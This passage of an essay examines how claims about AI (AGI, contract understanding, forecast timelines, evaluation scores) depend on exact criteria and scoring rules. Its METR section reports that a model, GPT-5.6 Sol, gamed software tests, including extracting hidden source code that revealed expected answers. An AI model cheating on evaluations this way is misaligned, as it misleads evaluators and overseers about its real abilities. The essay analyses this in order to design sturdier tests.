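Under OpenAI's charter definition, R is instead the people who do each job for a living, D is economically valuable work, and Astra has to outperform those people at most of that work. Astra could easily pass the first test and fail this one. The two results would not contradict each other, but a headline writer would have to choose which test to treat as the test for AGI.

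This removes some of the argument about Astra. Whether to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests becomes a setting of S, and ARC Prize and Brockman can both accept a separate result for each setting. Huang and Marcus can stop using the disputed word, as Chalmers suggested, and ask whether they expect the same marks.

If they don't, they disagree about a fact, which the test can settle. ARC Prize's doubt about closed games also remains, because 500 tasks with clear instructions may be a poor sample of a world that mostly doesn't give clear instructions. The institute could partly answer that doubt by including tasks in which people have to work out what needs doing. People would also still disagree about whether a system that passes deserves the name "AGI", which no mark could settle.

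A pass would not show that Astra can do a surgeon's or a physicist's work, or that it could design its own successor. It would mainly change what people call the model, unless a regulator or a customer has said how they would respond to it.

### "This model understands the contract it summarised"

Suppose the contract is an office lease. Clause 4 lets the tenant leave after three years with six months' notice. Clause 19, many pages later, cancels that right if she has ever paid the rent more than 14 days late. The model's summary mentions the right to leave but omits the exception.

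The summary is weak evidence in both directions. Many leases give the tenant a right to leave early, so a model could have written a plausible sentence about it without using this lease at all. A lawyer who understood clause 19 perfectly might also have left it out to save space. The following criterion asks for more:

> Given only the full lease, the model answers 100 new questions about what the lease requires in particular situations at least as accurately as newly qualified property lawyers who have the same text and two hours. A mistake that would cost the client more than a month's rent counts as five mistakes. Two senior lawyers mark the answers without knowing who wrote them.

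One question might describe a tenant who paid 20 days late in her first year and ask whether she can leave in her fourth. The correct answer is no. If the testers delete clause 19 and ask again, the correct answer becomes yes, so a model that gives the same answer both times isn't using the clause.

A simple word search could find the notice period, so a question that only asks for it should not count. A table of answers about standard leases would do well on ordinary clauses, which is a reason to include unusual ones. Disagreement among the senior lawyers may be a bigger problem. If they disagree about 10 of the 100 questions, a pass mark of 95 would require more agreement than the experts have. Whoever sets the test could drop those ten questions or accept either answer.

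The firm also has to decide what a pass would permit. A pass might be enough to let the model write a first draft that a lawyer reads, but not to let it advise tenants alone, where a wrong answer does more harm and the firm should be more confident before acting. Nor would a pass show that the model knows what this tenant wants, because a test of the lease doesn't cover whether she cares far more about being able to sublet than about leaving early.

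Everyone in the dispute about meaning could accept the model's marks. Searle could agree that it got 93 questions right and still say that it understood none of them, while Cappelen and Dever would take the answers as plain evidence that it understood. The firm doesn't have to wait for them to settle this. Freire and colleagues recommend "capacity-specific descriptions" of AI systems. A good example is "answers questions about this lease as accurately as a new lawyer", which is less exciting than "understands" but makes clear to a client what she is buying.

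### Forecasts that depend on the wording

Surveys about the future of AI are some of the best evidence that wording matters, because researchers can ask similar people different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. It asked some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

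An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, or come close. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two dates differ. They point out that only the first question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the second question, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job may have made full automation seem more distant. It may also have made the forecasts more realistic, so the gap doesn't show which date is the better forecast.

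Even the form of the answer changed the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a fixed year. Using the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the first group put it 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, collected another round of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports that the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098. The gap was still 56 years, and the researchers still could not fully explain it. The survey had 1,580 respondents, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. Because the survey has kept its definitions, the move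 to earlier dates is decent evidence that opinion has changed, though neither date is very reliable.

An abbreviation can hide which milestone a forecast refers to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey, uses "HLMI" for both *human-level* and *high-level* machine intelligence, so a reader who saw only "HLMI by 2060" could not tell which was meant. The survey gives a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060 and of high-level machine intelligence by 2076. The human-level milestone requires only that machines collectively be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. The 2060 figure comes from researchers first contacted in 2019, so the gap between the dates may partly reflect who answered.

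The table sets these dates beside forecasts from two other sources.

| Milestone | Whom the machines must match or beat | Year with a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | A typical college-educated person, on four tasks | 2028 |
| First general AI system | At least some humans, on a harder list | 2032 |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, at every task | 2047 (asked in 2023), 2042 (asked in 2024) |
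| AGI, as a panel of experts will judge it | The 90th-percentile professional, in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor | Human workers, in every occupation | 2116 (asked in 2023), 2098 (asked in 2024) |

The first two rows are Metaculus questions, with the dates shown on the site in late July 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria for the harder one. The harder question requires tasks "completable by at least some humans", including a two-hour Turing test in which people can send pictures and sound, and assembling a model car from instructions. A copy of the question on Longterm Wiki showed September 2032 in March 2026, so its date has been fairly stable.

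Many people would call either system "AGI" in conversation, though the dates are four years apart. Even the harder list may be too easy. In a tiny play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not call the first system to satisfy that list AGI. The percentage means little with so few traders, but the worry is reasonable because a fixed list of tasks can leave out the ability to learn anything else.

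*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's definition, which is the most complete of the five. The system must be on sale and must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. It can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if AI makes people better at their jobs. Superforecasters, people with strong records at general forecasting, gave a median date of 2047.

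An exact definition helps only if people repeat it exactly, but a footnote in the same article defines AGI as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than 90% of lawyers but worse than the best one would meet the main definition but not the one in the footnote.

Quoting the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out two details. First, the 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The panel's conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional date is somewhere between those years, though this is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers. Second, the question asked when most of the panel would *agree* that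 AGI exists, so an expert who expected the technology in 2040 and ten years of argument about it should have answered 2050.

Different groups gave the dates in the table, so wording can't explain all the differences between rows. High-level machine intelligence seems harder than the panel's AGI in most respects, since it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, but its latest date is eight years earlier. The 69-year gap within a single survey is much better evidence that wording matters, because the people answering the two questions were similar.

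### One set of runs and three results

The scoring rule alone can change a result just as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by their *50% time horizon*. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways.

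| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range METR trusts |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers leave out those four attempts. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so unless cheating counts as failure, a model that often cheats on long tasks can seem able to handle far longer ones. The tasks take people no more than about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so a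 figure of 270 hours has to come from extending the trend well past them.

Even the compromise of excluding the cheating affected the estimate, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. As a result, the interval for the middle figure runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Transformer notes that under the usual rule Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Setting Sol's 270 hours beside the usual figures for those models would compare different rules as well as different models.

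The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim. An employer who wants to know whether Sol can do the work should count cheating as failure. But an attempt that ends in cheating doesn't show that the model could not have solved the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. A security team wants to know whether a model can find weaknesses in the computer system it runs on, so it should count some of the cheating as success.

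### Arbitrary thresholds and published targets

A criterion for general intelligence needs an exact threshold for the same reason that a country needs a voting age. Chen and colleagues object that any such threshold would be arbitrary, and they are right that nothing important happens between 89% and 90% of a lawyer's tasks. But a country can set its voting age at 18 without believing that people suddenly mature at that age, although 6 or 60 would be unreasonable. A criterion's author can reduce the harm done by an arbitrary line by publishing the score as well as the verdict and saying whether the verdict would change if the threshold were 85% or 95%.

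A numerical threshold works least well when a lot depends on it. If a company loses billions at 90% and nothing at 89%, the parties will go to court over the last percentage point. It may be better to attach smaller consequences to several levels, or to make payments independent of the technology's progress, as OpenAI and Microsoft eventually did.

A second objection is that developers will aim at a criterion once it is public. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Sol is an unusually literal example, since the model itself searched for the hidden tests. Developers can also train a model on similar tasks so that its score rises much faster than its ability.

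Training a model for a test is harmless when the test measures exactly what people want. A law firm that needs help with unusual leases benefits if a company trains its model on thousands of them and it gets better at reading them. Such training is a problem when a few tasks are supposed to represent many others, as they are in any test for AGI. The remedy is to publish the criterion and the method of choosing tasks but keep the tasks secret, write new ones for each system, and sometimes test a related ability unannounced. If the criterion becomes a poor proxy and has to change, testers should keep the old version and report results on both for a while.

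Secret tasks make the choice of judge more important, because outsiders can't inspect them. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A published criterion should include the same kind of statement about its judge.

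### Dropping the word "AGI"

Some critics think no definition can fix the problems with the term "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Similarly, a doctor who calls a patient "healthy" describes his body and also approves of its condition. When people decide which abilities count as intelligence, they are partly deciding which abilities are worth having. Google DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, which excludes a plumber's skill. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which is to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, includes some physical skill.

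Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't consider such values a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and let more of the public help choose them. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a 2025 position paper by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, goes further, arguing that researchers should give up AGI as their overall aim and pursue more specific goals. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a related doubt in *Science* in 2024. Many cognitive scientists think that human intelligence is adapted to human problems, so it may not be "general" in the way that talk of AGI assumes.

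The sentence form addresses part of this. D and R show whose work counts and whom the machines must beat, and a comparison with human abilities doesn't require those abilities to be unlimited. Mitchell's doubt still applies to anyone who infers from success at D that a system will succeed at everything else. The form also doesn't determine who should choose D. An AI company working alone might write an exact criterion that leaves out nursing and childcare.

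Critics have a good case for dropping the word "AGI" from contracts, laws and safety rules. A rule about models that can help someone make a virus should name that ability, and adding "AGI" would only give people something to argue about. Dropping the word from public debate would be harder and perhaps not very useful. Amodei avoids "AGI" but needed "powerful AI" to replace it, and others now use "superintelligence", which is no clearer. People want a short word for a system that can do most of what humans can. "AGI" does little harm as the title of a written criterion, as long as the criterion appears beside it.

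### What a definition can't settle

"AGI" is a technical term, so its users can give it a meaning by agreement, as people did with "metre" and "bankrupt", but agreeing on a definition of "conscious" doesn't change who is conscious. Some surgical patients wake during an operation while a drug keeps their muscles from moving, and a few feel severe pain. If a hospital defined pain as crying out or flinching, it would record no pain in these patients, even though they would feel just as much.

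A company that defined consciousness as a score of 90 on some test would be making a mistake, because a system might pass without feeling anything, or suffer despite failing. A newborn baby would fail any test that relies on conversation. An even bigger problem is that nobody knows who could tell a right verdict from a wrong one. The test's designers can present it as evidence and say in advance how far a pass or a fail should change a reader's confidence that a system is conscious. They can leave the decision about how to treat the system to a separate weighing of the possible mistakes.

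Agreeing on definitions can settle only part of the dispute over whether a model's words have meaning. If philosophers distinguished a word's "role" from its "reference" and asked which of these a model's words have, some of their dispute would probably disappear. But they can't decide by agreement whether "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. Even if they stipulated that a name refers only when the speaker has met its bearer, someone born after Peano died in 1932 could still say something false about him.
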